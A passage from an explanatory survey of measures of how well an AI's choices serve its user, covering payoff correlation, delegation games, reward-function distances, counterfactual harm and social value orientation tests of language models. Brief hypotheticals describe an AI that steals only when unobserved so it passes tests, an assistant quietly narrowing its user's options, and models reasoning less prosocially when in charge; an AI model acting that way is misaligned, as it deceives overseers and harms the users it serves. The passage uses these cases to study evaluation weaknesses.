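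| Game | Correlation | Competitiveness index | Best total minus individual bests | Moss's coefficient | Effect of the AI's choice on the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-and-difference | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.67 | +1 |
| Sum-and-difference, roles swapped | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.8 | 0.9 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| T/B game where the AI helps | −0.99 | 0.97 | −8 | 0.33 | +1 |
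| T/B game where the AI hurts | 0.96 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.95 | −1 |

All four symmetric scores rate the last game as more harmonious than the one above it, or at least as having less at stake between the players. A human deciding whether to let the AI choose should rank the two games in the opposite order.

### Distances between preferences

A more careful way to compare two agents' preferences is to measure the distance between their utility functions. In a game with four outcomes, a utility function is a list of four numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood use this approach in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, where human principals leave all the choices to their AI agents. Before measuring the distance, they subtract a constant, such as the average, from each function and divide by a measure of the size of what remains. Functions that represent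 the same preferences are then at the same point, and functions that represent opposite preferences are at opposite points.

An agent's individual alignment with its principal is 1 minus half the distance between the points representing their preferences, so it is 1 when their preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. If we measure size by the square root of the average square, the distance is √(2 − 2 × correlation), and individual alignment is payoff correlation on another scale. A correlation of 0.8 becomes an alignment of 0.68, a correlation of 0 becomes 0.29, and a correlation of −0.8 becomes 0.05.

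Some measures of size count preferences as completely misaligned even when they are not exact opposites. Suppose we use the largest absolute value, and one agent's utilities for three outcomes are −1, 0 and 1. The opposite preferences, 1, 0 and −1, are at the maximum distance of 2, but so are 1, 1 and −1. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood therefore require a measure for which only opposite preferences count as completely misaligned.

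Their running example has two self-driving cars that each take either the Autobahn or a beachfront road. The payoffs are as follows.

| First car's route, second car's route | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The Autobahn is dominant for both cars, so the passengers get a total of 5 when they could have had 10. For simplicity, the worked example measures size by the largest absolute value. The first car then has an alignment of 1/3 with its passenger and the second has 5/6.

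Good preferences don't help if an agent can't act on them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* defines an agent's individual capability as how far its payoff rises from the worst toward the best it could get, given what the others do. Kosoy's coefficient uses the same kind of scale, but for the other agent's payoff.

Two further measures describe the agents as a group. Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences are to the group's total, giving more weight to agents with stronger preferences. Collective capability measures how much of the loss from selfish play the agents avoid, for instance by communicating or making commitments.

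Perfect scores on the individual measures don't guarantee a good result. If the principals are in a prisoner's dilemma, agents that perfectly share their preferences and always play best responses will defect, and nearly all of the possible welfare can be lost. High collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names an amount and both receive roughly the lower one, with a small bonus for whoever named it. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest possible amount. As the number of possible amounts grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but so does the share of welfare lost at the equilibrium.

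### From a symmetric distance to a directed loss

The main theorem in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible average. The limit is a sum of four terms:

1. the misalignment of each agent with its principal, weighted by the strength of the principal's preferences;
2. the cost of the agents' individual mistakes;
3. the cost of their failure to cooperate;
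4. a remainder for any mismatch between how much the agents' trade-offs favour each principal and how much the principals' own welfare measure does.

The remainder is zero if the agents' payoffs have the same relative scales as the principals', or if all the agents have the same preferences. Otherwise even faithful agents can pick the wrong compromise, as the two assistants did when they chose the plan with the lower total for their employers. The cars have the same problem because the second passenger's payoffs vary three times as much as the first's, while the cars' payoffs vary equally.

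Consider one AI that makes all the choices for one human. If their standardised utility functions are close, they can't differ by much on any single outcome. Suppose they never differ by more than D. The AI picks the outcome it rates highest. The human rates their own favourite outcome at most D higher than the AI does, and rates the AI's pick at most D lower than the AI does. The human therefore loses at most 2D in standardised units compared with getting their favourite outcome. Multiplying by the size of the human's utility function converts this into the human's own units.

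For example, suppose that an AI chooses among four outcomes on a human's behalf.

| Outcome | Human's payoff | First AI's payoff | Second AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each AI's payoffs have a correlation of 0.8 with the human's. The theorem guarantees that the human loses at most about 2.8, which is a weak bound because the worst possible loss is 3. In fact, the human loses 1 when the first AI picks R and nothing when the second picks S. Both AIs are the same distance from the human because the distance doesn't depend on whether they disagree about the best outcomes or the worst ones.

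The bound applies to the human's loss, which is a directed quantity even though the distance is symmetric. The direction comes from assuming that the AI makes the choice and from measuring the loss in the human's payoffs. We can't apply this argument directly to the sum-and-difference game, where the human also chooses.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood tested their results on randomly generated games. In one set of games with about ten outcomes each, they varied one of the four measures at a time and held the other three at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The same pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the guarantees were looser.

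They also tried to estimate the measures from samples, using 100 random games of various sizes with up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because one can estimate it from the payoffs of the sampled outcomes, whereas capability depends on what the agents could have done instead. But this assumes that the sample contains both the agents' and the principals' payoffs, which are hard to obtain for a real AI.

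Even good estimates can leave the outcome quite uncertain. In the car example, suppose the cars' own payoffs total 7 out of a possible 8. Depending on how the cars reach that total, the passengers' total could fall short of its maximum of 10 by as little as 0.875 or as much as 4.5.

### Reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI to earn rewards, similarly want to know how bad it would be to train on one reward function when another is correct. Comparing the two functions number by number isn't very informative, because different functions can rank every policy (way of choosing actions) in the same order. For instance, giving an agent a bonus for entering a room and taking the bonus away when it leaves doesn't necessarily change which policies are better.

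EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, and the later STARC family deal with this by standardising the reward functions before comparing them. One STARC distance, described in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, divides each function by its size, and halves the distance between the results. The final value is near 0 when the functions rank policies in almost the same order and near 1 when the orders are almost opposite.

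According to the same explanation, unrelated reward functions score near 0.5, and almost all pairs fall there. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, the figure should be about 0.71, because two points at right angles on a sphere of radius 1 are √2 apart, out of a maximum of 2. In either case, we'd expect a score in the middle of the scale from an AI whose goals have nothing to do with the user's, so such a score doesn't mean that the AI is half aligned with its user.

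*STARC* (2023) proves that these distances give both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, the most one can lose under the correct reward function while improving under the other. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the upper limit in two steps much like those above. First, the distance limits how differently two reward functions can value any policy. Second, a policy that is at least as good as another under one function can't be much worse under the other.

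The lower limit also concerns the worst case, so a large distance doesn't show that an AI will do harm in practice. For example, the second AI in the table above picks the human's favourite outcome, but if only P and Q were available, it would pick P and leave the human worse off by 1. A distance over all outcomes counts this disagreement, which is useful if we don't know which options the AI will have later.

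### When to use a symmetric score

If the payoff correlation is exactly 1, each agent's best choice for itself is also its best choice for the other, so a symmetric score is enough to show that each agent's choices serve the other's goals. If the correlation is exactly −1, each agent's best choice for itself is its worst choice for the other. The T/B games show that values near 1 or −1 don't justify these conclusions when both agents have choices to make.

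Symmetric scores are also the right tool when the question is about the pair. For example, someone choosing a joint project for two companies may want to know how much conflict to expect, rather than which company will benefit the other more. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* uses its rank correlation in this way. The correlation is positive wherever it is defined, so the debaters always have some room to cooperate. It is higher in longer debates, and within a narrow range of weights on truth that depends on the debate's length. A designer could use this to decide how long a debate should be without knowing which debater helps the other.

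## Scoring a choice by what the other agent gains from it

Holding the human's choice fixed and varying only the AI's turned payoff correlation into a directed measure. Kosoy's coefficient also holds A's strategy fixed, and it places A's payoff on a scale from the worst to the best that B could have done:

coefficient of B towards A = (A's expected payoff − the least B could have given A) / (the most B could have given A − the least)

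In the sum-and-difference game, suppose both agents pick 2. The human gets 4, and would have got 3 if the AI had picked 1, so the AI's coefficient towards the human is (4 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 1. The AI gets 0, and would have got 1 if the human had picked 1, so the human's coefficient towards the AI is (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0. If the agents swap roles, the two coefficients swap too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates has a coefficient of 1 and a player who defects has a coefficient of 0, whatever the other player does. When B has only two options and they differ in value to A, the coefficient is the probability that B takes the one that is better for A. A player who cooperates three times out of four therefore has a coefficient of 0.75.

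The formula measures only how much A benefits, so B's own payoffs don't appear in it. If B loses at matching pennies on purpose, B therefore scores 1, although the game is zero-sum. Turner considered this independence from B's payoffs an advantage.

Putting the chooser's own payoff into the same formula gives the measure of individual capability from delegation games. Computing both scores for the same choice shows whether the chooser gave up any of its own payoff.

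| Choice | Score for the chooser's own payoff | Score for the other agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-and-difference game: the AI picks 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum-and-difference game: the human picks 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 1 | 0 |

### Adding an assumption about B's strategy

Kosoy pointed out that we can make the score depend on B's payoffs again by assuming something about how B plays. If B always makes a best response, then B scores 0 in every constant-sum game and 1 in every common-payoff game, provided B's choice matters to A. These are the two ends of the scale that Turner originally wanted. The score now describes B's incentives, but its accuracy depends on the assumption. For example, a driver who misjudges which side of the road the other driver will take scores 0, even though both drivers want the same thing.

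Another problem with assuming an equilibrium is that the score can be undefined. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, A shows heads half the time, so A's expected payoff is 0 whatever B does, and the formula gives 0/0. The same happens with the two drivers if each picks a side by tossing a coin, which is also an equilibrium. Kosoy avoids this by letting B choose after seeing A's choice. B then always wins at matching pennies and scores 0, while the second driver picks the same side as the first and scores 1.

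Turner suggested counting 0/0 as 1, since B has no way to act against A's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave it undefined, because one could equally well describe B as completely opposed to A. If the human's payoff in the sum-and-difference game is x + y/1000, the AI scores 1 for picking 2. If it is x − y/1000, the same choice scores 0. If it is just x, there is no reason to prefer either score.

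Leaving the score undefined for choices that don't affect the user is also safer in practice. If an assistant makes 90 such choices and takes the worst option for the user in 10 others, its average score is 0.9 when the 90 each count as 1, and 0 when we leave them out.

### From single choices to an agent

Averaging the coefficient over many situations answers much of the objection that it measures actions rather than agents. The average estimates how well the agent's choices tend to serve the other agent in situations like those sampled.

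The average may not hold for situations outside the sample. An AI that steals only when nobody is watching gets a perfect average if somebody is watching in every test. The average also doesn't measure motives, since a well-meaning but often mistaken assistant could score the same as one that picks at random. And unless we weight the choices by their stakes, choosing a font counts as much as choosing a surgeon.

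Scoring choices one at a time creates a further problem, because an agent can change its own later options. Suppose an assistant could get its user a result worth 0, 1 or 10. It first cancels a booking, which rules out the 10, and then picks the 1. The second choice scores 1 because it was the best option left. If we treat the two steps as a single strategy, the score is 0.1.

### The worst option sets the scale

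Adding an option that is terrible for the human raises the AI's coefficient even if the AI never chooses it, as the −100 option did in the sum-and-difference game. For example, if the options are worth 0, 1 and 10 to the human, choosing the option worth 1 scores (1 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.1. If there is also an option worth −90, the same choice scores (1 + 90)/(10 + 90) = 0.91, and even the option worth 0 scores 0.9.

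Almost any capable AI has an option that would seriously harm the other agent. A program that can send email for its user can also insult the user's employer, and most other messages score well by comparison. We could leave out options the AI would never choose, but then someone has to decide which those are.

A simpler remedy is to compare the choice with a baseline other than the worst option. If doing nothing is worth 0, choosing the option worth 1 gains the human 1, with or without the terrible option. This gain is in the human's units, so it changes if we rescale the payoffs. Dividing it by the gap between the baseline and the best option removes the units. The choice then scores 0.1 whether or not the terrible option is available, and the terrible option scores −9. The new score has no lower limit, and it is undefined if the baseline is already the best the AI could do.

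### Counterfactual harm

Comparing averages with a baseline can hide that some people lose while others gain. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure losses and gains separately. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. For each possible case, they compare the person's utility with what it would have been under a default action. Expected harm is the average loss, counting any gain as 0, and expected benefit is the average gain, counting any loss as 0. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility from the default.

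Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the results are as follows.

| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
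| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The 0.1 comes from the patients killed by treatment 2 who would have recovered without it. Kosoy's coefficient is 1 whichever treatment the doctor gives, because the survival rates are the same. But Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. To reflect this, they multiply expected harm by a number λ, the degree of harm aversion, and subtract the result from expected utility.

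In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an AI manages Alice's $80 investment. Her return is uncertain, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The AI can multiply the return by any number up to 20, add a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An AI that maximises her expected return multiplies by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. One that penalises variance never adds the $10, and if the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment. One that penalises harm multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 12 and otherwise adds the $10, so it never reduces her expected return.

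Harm is much harder to measure than average gain. A trial of either treatment would show 80% survival against 50% without treatment. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done both with and without treatment, so these figures are consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.2. To tell the treatments apart, we need to know how they work. Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that observing an AI's behaviour lets us bound how much harm the AI expects its decisions to cause, but not determine the exact amount.

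It also helps to report both how many people lose and how much. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines two measures for an action that is better on average than the alternative. The "harm rate" is the share of people who do worse under that action, and the "harm value" is the expected loss.

### Which baseline?

The right default depends on what one agent owes the other, so it isn't always doing nothing. Richens and colleagues compare a passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient with a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment. The passer-by had no duty to help, so the default is no treatment and the harm is 0. Because the doctor did have a duty, the default is the standard treatment, and failing to give it counts as positive harm. Similarly, an AI assistant that ignores its instructions does no harm if the default is having no assistant, but it does a good deal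 of harm if the default is an ordinary employee doing the job.

Another difficulty arises when someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left them alone. Richens and colleagues still find harm if they compare the theft with a case in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve, as in reality, doesn't either. They use the ordinary comparison, which lets the other person's behaviour change, when someone acts in order to prevent what the other person would do, such as to spare the victim something worse.

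*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects to using no treatment as the default because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. This is a good reason not to minimise harm alone. The objection is weaker against the combined score that Richens and colleagues propose, which is still higher for treatment 2 than for no treatment unless λ is above 3.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action counts as harm only if it causes an outcome below that level and another action could have led to a better one. The amount of harm is the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower.

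Suppose the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20. A customer with $5 in cash who gives all of it does the waiter no harm, but one who gives $1 of the $5 does $4 of harm. A customer with $30 does no harm by giving $20 or more. Kosoy's coefficient is 1 for giving $5 out of $5, 0.2 for $1 out of $5, and 0.67 for $20 out of $30. With a default level, we can say that the customer who gives $20 out of $30 could have given more but did not harm the waiter. Beckers and colleagues also allow a range of defaults, so that an outcome can be neither a harm nor a benefit.

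If the default is being cured, they find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that this compares each patient's treatment with the best one for that patient, and that we would normally say treatment 1 failed to help these people rather than harmed them. Their reply is convincing if we are judging a doctor who couldn't have known which patients would respond to which treatment. Kosoy's coefficient avoids this kind of hindsight, as long as the expected payoffs reflect only what the chooser could know.

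People may also disagree about whether to judge a single decision or a policy. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe an AI that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies. The family compares the AI's diagnosis with the one a doctor would probably have made. The hospital says using the AI is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

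Someone deciding whether to use an AI needs to know what would happen without it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) therefore takes the user's unaided decision as the baseline, and separates the decisions the AI improved from those it made worse. This distinction might reasonably matter to a patient. If a doctor reads 85 out of 100 scans correctly alone and 90 with an AI, the AI may have corrected five mistakes and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused 10.

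Whichever baseline we choose, we should use it throughout. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows what can go wrong otherwise, using three imaginary options for patients with latent tuberculosis. It ranks the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 in 6 die (rank 1) | 5 in 6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
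| Strong antibiotics | 1 in 2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1 in 2 recover, with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5 in 6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (rank 3) | 1 in 6 recover, without side effects (rank 6) |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. All three options have the same average rank, 3.5, so the cycle comes from counting how many patients do better or worse and ignoring by how much. A company could go through the same kind of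 cycle if it tests each new version of an assistant only against the last one, by the share of users who do better.

### What an agent gives up

The measures so far give B full credit for helping A even when B gives up nothing to do it. Other measures depend on how much B is willing to sacrifice. One participant in the 2021 discussion proposed scoring a player by how much of their own payoff they would give up for each unit the other player gains. A player who helps only when it doesn't reduce their own payoff scores 0, one who maximises the total payoff scores 1, and one who cares only about the other player scores infinity.

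The participant later noticed that the formal definition had the direction reversed. We can restate it as a weight, where B gives A's payoff a weight of w if B will accept a loss of 1 whenever A gains more than 1/w.

As with the weights in De Luca's subjective payoffs, a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma has a weight of at least 0.5, and one who defects has a weight of at most 0.5. In the sum-and-difference game, the human declines to give up 1 so that the AI can gain 1, which suggests a weight of at most 1. The AI gives up nothing by picking 2, so its choice is no evidence that it cares about the human, even though its Kosoy coefficient is 1.

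This weight changes with the units of either player's payoffs, so experiments usually measure both players' payoffs in money or points. The proposal also depends on Turner's reading of payoffs, which excludes B's concern for A. If payoffs included that concern, helping A out of concern would not count as a sacrifice.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists have studied such trade-offs for decades under the name social value orientation, which means how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a widely used test, the slider task. It has six main items, each offering a range of ways to allocate points between oneself and another person. The score is an angle:

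angle = arctan[(average points for the other − 50) / (average points for oneself − 50)]

The table gives the two ends of each range and the choice that is best for the other person. The chooser's points come first.

| Item | First option | Last option | Best for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 50, 100 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 50, 100 |
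| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Average | 78.3, 66.7 | 81.7, 58.3 | 70, 86.7 |
| Angle | 30.5° | 14.7° | 61.4° |

A perfect altruist, who always makes the choices in the last column, scores arctan(36.7/20), or about 61.4°. Someone who only wants points for themselves scores between −7.8° and 7.8°, depending on their choice in item 5, where every option gives them 85 points. Murphy and colleagues call people altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualistic between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°.

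The angle is only a rough guide to the weight w. Anyone who consistently uses a weight between about 0.43 and 1 makes the same six choices and gets an angle of 37.1°. People with weights of 0.45 and 0.95 therefore get the same angle, even though the first would defect in the prisoner's dilemma above and the second would cooperate.

People's answers are quite stable. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, the correlation between their two angles was 0.915, and 89% stayed in the same category. Over the whole study, about 59% of classifications were prosocial and 35% individualistic. The angle only weakly predicted cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Among 100 other people who played the game once for money, the correlation was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation.

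### Giving these tests to language models

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that tests of social value orientation mostly find language models to be prosocial. More recent results suggest that the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the six items above, with nine options for each. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and calculated the angles from the probabilities that each model assigned to the options. One version of the prompt told the model to choose as a participant, and the other told it to predict what a participant would choose. They also ran both versions with the options in reverse order.

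The average angles all lay roughly between 8° and 37°, but they were not stable. They tended to be higher when the models were predicting someone else's choice, and with the options in their usual order, this change moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial. Reversing the options tended to lower the angle, although it raised GPT-5.4's. A preference for early options could produce a large shift by itself. A model that always picked the first option, regardless of the points, would score 30.5° in the usual order and 14.7° in reverse, which would move it from prosocial to individualistic.

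Saponara and colleagues also had the models play a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while a pot of points grows, and whoever stops gets three quarters of it. On average, a model's angle did not predict how it played. But when the prompt gave the models a real person's answers to the slider task and told them to act accordingly, a higher angle generally made them less likely to stop. The only exception was the last turn of a version in which continuing left both players with nothing. Stopping there was the more helpful choice because it gave the other player 60 points instead of 0.

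These prompts also made the models play more like humans, reducing the average error in their probabilities of stopping by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in the other. The models can evidently work out what a generous person would do, but that doesn't mean they have a stable level of generosity of their own.

The assigned role mattered in other experiments too. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned angles to models in a resource-sharing game. Models with selfish angles were far more likely than those with prosocial ones to ask for more than they offered in a trade. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) had models share a resource as leaders or subordinates and classified their written reasoning. In every model and version of the game, the subordinates' reasoning was more prosocial than the leaders'. This is worrying if we use such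 a test to decide how much power to give an AI, because a model we test as a subordinate may reason differently when it is in charge.

Researchers also use the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Each dollar given costs the giver one dollar, so a player who puts a constant weight below 1 on the other's gain, relative to their own, would keep everything, and one with a weight above 1 would give everything away. An even split is more likely to reflect a norm of fairness than a particular weight.

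*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that slight changes in a prompt can significantly affect how models divide the money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used pots of $5 to $15 and several wordings of the instructions. Models that reason before answering gave more when sadness was induced, as people do, but the effect was weaker and less consistent in other models. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts for dividing $100 that differ only in whether they describe the model as "generous" or "selfish".

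This money is of no use to a language model, so giving it away is not much of a sacrifice. A better test would put helping the user in conflict with something training has rewarded, such as finishing a task or getting a high score.

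## Comparing how two agents rank the same choices

To measure what an agent would sacrifice, we need both agents' payoffs in comparable units. We don't need this to compare how the two agents rank the same options. The participant in the 2021 discussion who came up with the stealing example proposed ranking B's options twice, once by how good they are for A and once by how good they are for B. Both rankings assume that A replies after seeing B's choice. B's score towards A is the similarity of the two rankings, from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are identical.

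In the sum-and-difference game, each agent picks 2 whatever the other does. When the AI picks y=2 instead of y=1, both payoffs rise, so both agents rank y=2 first and the AI's score towards the human is 1. When the human picks x=2 instead of x=1, the human's payoff rises but the AI's falls, so they rank the human's choices in opposite order and the human's score towards the AI is −1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best reply is always to defect, which is better for that player and worse for the other. B's score towards A and A's score towards B are therefore both −1. B's score stays at −1 even if B cooperates, whereas Kosoy's coefficient would then be 1, because rank agreement measures how far the two agents' interests coincide over B's options, not whether B's actual choice benefits A.

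Assuming that A replies after B makes the score undefined in some games. When two drivers each choose a side of the road, A will take whichever side B takes, so both of B's options are equally good for both drivers. In matching pennies, A wins whatever B shows, so B's options are again equally good for each player. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish the drivers, who want the same thing, from the players of matching pennies, who want opposite things.

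If we hold A's choice fixed instead, as Kosoy's coefficient does, the drivers score 1 and the players of matching pennies score −1, unless A chooses each option with equal probability. This version suits a human who acts without knowing what the AI has done, while the original is better for one who can see the AI's choice and respond to it.

### Kendall's tau

With more than two options, two rankings can agree in part. The standard measure of this is Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. We compare the options two at a time. A pair is concordant if both agents prefer the same option and discordant if they prefer different ones. If there are no ties,

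tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

If the AI has to choose between two of the options, picked at random, the probability that it chooses the one the human prefers is (1 + tau)/2.

A version called tau-b allows for ties:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

Here P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, X is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the second. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses tau-b to check whether a reward function ranks an agent's behaviour in the same order as a person does. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) explains that the person compares pairs of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. The coefficient measures how often the trajectory the person judged better also has the higher expected reward. The person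 doesn't have to say how much better it is, or even rank all the trajectories.

Tau-b is slightly too strict for measuring how well one agent serves another. Suppose an AI and a human rank four options the same way, except that the human is indifferent between the last two and the AI is not. There are five concordant pairs and one tie, so tau-b is 5/√30, or about 0.91, even though none of the AI's preferences conflict with the human's. A better measure leaves out pairs where the human is indifferent.

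### Rankings ignore the stakes

Suppose the AI ranks four options a, b, c, d, from best to worst. If these are worth 10, 100, 5 and 0 to the human, the two agents disagree only about the order of a and b. Tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the AI's first choice gives the human 10. If the options are worth 100, 10, 0 and 5, the agents disagree only about the order of c and d. Tau is still 0.67, but the AI's first choice gives the human 100.

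One remedy is to give more weight to the top of the AI's ranking. We could give the options weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and multiply two options' weights to get the weight of their pair. A disagreement about a and b then counts six times as much as one about c and d. Another remedy is to weight each pair by the difference between its two payoffs for the human. The table also includes a case in which a is worth 99.

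| Human's payoffs from a, b, c, d | Tau | Weighted by position | Weighted by the human's payoffs | Human's payoff from the AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 5, 0 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 10 |
| 99, 100, 5, 0 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 100, 10, 0, 5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 100 |

Weighting by position distinguishes the first case from the last, but not from the second, where the AI's choice lowers the human's payoff by only 1. Weighting by payoffs does distinguish the first two, but it requires knowing the human's payoffs and not just their ranking. If we know those and the AI can always choose freely among all four options, Kosoy's coefficient is simpler, since only the AI's first choice matters. The lower ranks matter when some options may be unavailable.

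Rank agreement also fails the test of adding an unused option. In the sum-and-difference game with the roles swapped, the AI's score towards the human is −1. If the AI gains an option that is terrible for both agents, two of the three pairs are concordant and the score rises to 0.33. With ten such options, ranked in the same order by both agents, the score is 0.97. Weighting by position lowers it only to 0.75. A capable AI has many options that neither it nor its user would want, so a high tau over all its options is not very informative.

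*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) compares several learned reward functions with the true one. Those with a higher tau did not necessarily produce better behaviour when used for training. This may be because training pushes an agent towards whatever the learned reward function rates most highly, so mistakes near the top of the ranking do more damage than others. The trained agent may also behave in ways that the ranked examples didn't include.

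### Counting shared preferred outcomes

Another proposal in the 2021 discussion was to count the outcomes that both players prefer. For each choice the second player could make, we mark the cell that is best for the first player, then do the same with the roles reversed. The first player's alignment with the second is the share of the first player's marked cells that are also marked for the second player.

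A second participant replied with two games. In both, the first player picks the row, and the first number in each cell is that player's payoff.

| First game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0.8, −1 |

| Second game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

In the first game, the players share only one of their two marked cells, so the score is 50%. But Left is dominant for the second player, and the first player's best response is Top. They each get 1, which is the best outcome for both.

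In the second game, the players share both of their marked cells, so the score is 100%, but they disagree about which of these cells is better. The game also has an equilibrium in which each player, with probability 2/3, makes the choice that could give them 1. They then fail to coordinate five times out of nine, and each gets only 1/3 on average. The proposer conceded that the score works better when players move in turn.

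These examples are convincing, and the score also has a more basic problem. Any cell that both players mark is a Nash equilibrium, so the score just counts equilibria in fixed choices. If there are no ties and both players have the same number of options, they mark the same number of cells, so the score is the same in both directions. It is 50% in the sum-and-difference game, with or without swapped roles, and also in the prisoner's dilemma.

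Comparing rankings gives 1 in both directions in the first game and −1 in both directions in the second. The −1 is too low, since both players would much rather coordinate on either good outcome than fail to coordinate. The ranking method ignores the risk of failure because it assumes that the second mover will always coordinate.

### Factoredness

Engineers had worked on a similar problem long before the 2021 discussion. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to reward individual agents in a large system, such as a fleet of planetary rovers, so that the whole system does well. An agent's private reward should rise whenever the agent does something that helps the system.

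Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, express this as a percentile. They hold the other agents' moves fixed and ask what share of an agent's possible moves are no better than the one it made. They call the system "factored" if this share is always the same whether moves are scored by the agent's private reward or by the system's reward.

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turned this yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. Let g be the agent's private reward and G the system's. If z is the current situation and z′ is one that differs only in what this agent does, then

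factoredness = share of alternatives z′ for which [g(z) − g(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0

The product is positive when both rewards move in the same direction. As written, the formula counts a change that alters neither reward as a disagreement, so we should exclude such changes.

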